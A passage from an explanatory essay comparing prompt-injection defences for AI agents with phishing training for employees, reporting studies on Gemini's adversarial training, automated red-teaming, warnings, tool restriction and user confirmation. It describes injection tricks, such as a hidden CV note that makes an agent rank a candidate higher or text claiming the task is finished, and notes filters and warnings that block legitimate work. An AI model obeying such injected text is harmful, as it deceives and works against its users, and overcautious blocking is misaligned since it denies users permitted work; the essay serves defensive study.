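The comparison is unfair to Gemini because the researchers used about 2,000 trial queries to develop each of its new injections, whereas the employees received stock emails that nobody had refined against them. But it may also overstate the benefit of Gemini's training, because the "without" column shows an older and less capable model.

Even so, the gap between 18 and 94.6 per cent shows why a defence should be tested against new injections as well as old ones. The researchers say that they would have overestimated Gemini 2.5's resistance if they had used only the old injections. The results were better across all the search methods, with the success rate of new injections falling by about 47 percentage points on average. One method, which looked for odd strings of tokens, failed completely with the calendar tool.

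More training examples don't necessarily help. Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers trained a small model separately on 7,132 working attacks from one automated tool and 4,282 from another. New attacks hijacked the model trained on the larger collection in up to 19 of 40 tasks, compared with 11 for the other. The test was small and used tasks chosen for their weakness, but the larger collection gave worse results in three of the four set-ups. The researchers think that the tools kept rewording a few successful tricks, such as telling the agent that it had already finished the user's task.

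The same researchers built a system that rewards the attacking tool for finding new kinds of trick and trains the agent to compare each step with the user's request before taking it. Attackers who rewrote their injections about 250 times still succeeded at up to 10 per cent of the 40 weak spots. The agent finished slightly more ordinary tasks than before, so the training hadn't made it overcautious. Other defences produce the indiscriminate suspicion that Modirrousta-Galian and Higham found in people. A filter that discarded every document it flagged blocked most attacks, but the agent using it completed the user's task only 16 per cent of the time.

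### Why training works differently

One reason is that people can ignore a lesson. More than half of the training sessions at the healthcare organisation ended within ten seconds, and employees completed only 24 per cent of them. Those who had completed an interactive lesson were less likely to click later, but they may have been more careful to begin with. A model cannot end its training early, and the training does not need to be engaging to change it.

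People also forget what they are taught, and Ho and colleagues cite studies in which the benefit of a lesson had disappeared after one month, or after four to five. The evidence is more mixed on whether people tire of the exercises or resent them. Some studies report stress and fatigue from too many warnings, but in others employees said they welcomed the practice. Ho and colleagues found no sign of fatigue, since people completed repeat lessons as often as first ones.

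A fake phishing email may also teach people that clicking is safe, because nothing bad happens when they do it. *Breaking Bad Email Habits* (Hydari, Adjerid and colleagues, 2026) followed 19,341 university employees through 17 fake phishing campaigns. Employees who had clicked on one email clicked on the next one 20.0 per cent of the time, compared with 9.3 per cent for those who hadn't. Much of that gap came from lasting differences between people. But the researchers estimated that clicking and then seeing the training lesson that followed raised the chance of another click by 1.4 to 7.1 percentage points. Lessons that explained the emotional appeal of the email or urged people to report such messages largely removed the effect.

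The employees were more likely to repeat a mistake when the next email used similar forms of persuasion, which is where a lesson should have helped most. Almost the reverse happened with Gemini, which mostly stopped following the old injections but still followed new ones.

Developers can also change every copy of a model at once. OpenAI trained an automated attacker against its browser agent, then trained the agent on the attacks that succeeded and sent the new version to all users. An employer cannot pass one person's experience on to everyone else so completely. The nearest equivalent is for one employee to report a fake email, so that a security team that responds quickly could remove it from the other inboxes. In the trial by Rozema and Davis, each fake email went to several groups of employees, and in 36 to 55 per cent of cases somebody in the group reported it before anyone acted on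 it. Training made no significant difference to how often a report came first, so the protection came from having many readers and a reporting button.

### Remedies with no counterpart

Some human defences depend on what people want. An employee may guard against fraud to avoid a reprimand, a lost bonus or embarrassment, or may take pride in catching a cheat. A language model has no reputation that carries over from one conversation to the next unless somebody keeps a record. A developer can retrain a model after a failure, which changes its later behaviour, but this doesn't depend on the model fearing retraining in advance. Sanctions and reputation still affect the company behind the agent, which can lose customers or pay a fine.

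But a threat may work partly as a reminder, and reminders do carry over to machines. Ho and colleagues describe an experiment by Lain and colleagues in which emails warning employees about the consequences of future failures worked as well as training. Researchers testing Gemini 2.0 added a warning not to expose private information, placed after the untrusted text. The best search method then succeeded 10.8 per cent of the time with the calendar tool, compared with 100 per cent without a warning. A description of injection attacks with examples, placed before the untrusted text, helped only slightly. For Gemini 2.5, the warning reduced the success rate from 94.6 to 6.2 per cent.

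A warning can help a model, although it didn't help GPT-3 in Goodside's informal trial in 2022. It can also make an assistant withhold private information that a user wants to share with somebody they trust.

Engineers, for their part, can do things to an agent that no manager can do to a clerk:

- They can change the form in which it receives information, for example by marking where untrusted text begins and ends or by choosing where a warning goes.
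- They can restrict its tools exactly. An agent without a tool for sending email can't send one, and OpenAI advises people to let its browser agent work without access to their accounts where possible. A clerk can't temporarily forget the customers' addresses.
- They can run it on an isolated machine, as Google does when Gemini browses the web or runs code.
- They can inspect its internal states and its written reasoning. Anthropic uses real-time probes among the safeguards around its model Fable 5.1, and OpenAI's automated attacker could read the reasoning of the agent it was attacking, which OpenAI doesn't show to outsiders.

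None of these removes the need to decide what the agent should do. An email assistant that can't send email is safe from the resignation attack but much less useful.

### Asking a person to confirm

When an agent may have made a mistake, the usual remedy is to ask its user, which assumes that the user will notice what the agent missed. *Are You Sure?* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) tested that assumption with 303 people, who each completed three realistic tasks with an AI agent that the researchers had compromised. In one task, a hidden note in a CV made the agent rank that candidate higher. In another, the agent inflated a travel company's price so that its competitor looked cheaper.

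Participants saw one of three kinds of warning. Among those who saw a notice at the start, 8.6 per cent later said they had noticed, or might have noticed, something unusual in the agent's output. The figure was 20.0 per cent with a small reminder beside every answer, and 25.0 per cent with an alert that interrupted the task when the output looked suspicious and had to be acknowledged. The paper gives two different sets of group sizes. With either set, the gap between the notice and the alert is unlikely to be due to chance, but the gap between the reminder and the alert could easily be.

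Three-quarters of the people who had seen a warning interrupt their work reported nothing odd. Yet 75.3 per cent had said beforehand that they felt sure they could spot problems with AI. Participants rated a medical task as the most dangerous, but noticed the attack in it only 7.3 per cent of the time. One said they had been concentrating on solving the problem. People with technical expertise did slightly worse than the others, perhaps because they judged the quality of the agent's work and assumed nobody had interfered with it.

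Supervision did better in *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, where 22 people completed half of 16 web tasks themselves and watched recordings of OpenAI's agent Operator doing the other half. They could approve what it did or stop the task. According to the text, supervision helped in 14 of the 16 tasks, but the table shows improvement in ten, no change in four and worse results in two. Only about 11 people did each task themselves and about 11 supervised it, so the figures for single tasks are rough. For preselected options, people avoided the trap 33 per cent of the time when working alone and 80 per cent when supervising.

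People supervising an agent often avoided a trap without recognising it, because they stopped the task when the agent did something unexpected, such as skipping the terms and conditions. They also looked at less of the page. One participant missed the other products because the agent had already chosen: "I did not even see other ones". Participants reported noticing somewhat fewer dark patterns when supervising than when working alone.

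When the researchers tested Operator by itself earlier, it stopped to ask the user at five of the 16 traps. At those five, people supervising it avoided the trap 54 per cent of the time on average, compared with 33 per cent for people working alone. Users may therefore still decide badly even when an agent recognises that a decision matters and stops to ask them.

The two experiments suggest that a request for confirmation works best when the user already knows the answer. Somebody who sees "Send this resignation letter to your chief executive?" knows immediately that something is wrong. But to answer "Are you sure about this ranking?", the user would have to reread every CV, which is the work they had given to the agent. Li and colleagues similarly conclude that a warning should interrupt people and give them something easy to check.

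OpenAI's help pages give an example of a request that is easy to check. A link may help a user find a car but also reveal to the car search service that the user lives in London. A person needs no knowledge of security to judge whether that is acceptable. Such requests also have to be rare. OpenAI decided against relying on a list of trusted websites partly because strict rules would cause frequent false alarms, which train people to click through without thinking.

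### What each side has borrowed

Spending limits, approvals and restricted access, which protect an organisation after somebody makes a mistake, have been the most useful defences for AI security to borrow. Developers also run automated attacks against their own agents, much as organisations send their employees fake phishing emails. These exercises work better on models than on employees, provided that the attacks keep changing.

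Borrowing defences has misled people when they assumed that a familiar fix would work on a different weakness. Developers who thought of prompt injection as another form of SQL injection could wrongly expect a complete fix, and a filter modelled on the retina seemed to protect image networks until attackers could include the filter in their calculations. Comparing people to machines can also mislead. The healthcare organisation in Ho's trial told its employees to "Be a Human Firewall", as if a person could inspect every message as consistently as software applies a rule, but nearly a third of the untrained group clicked on the email about holidays.

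Offices could instead adopt the assumption that OpenAI took from customer service, and plan for someone eventually clicking a phishing link. Hardware security keys already protect password logins in this way. A key works only on the website where its owner registered it, so it won't sign in to a forged page, however convincing the page looks.
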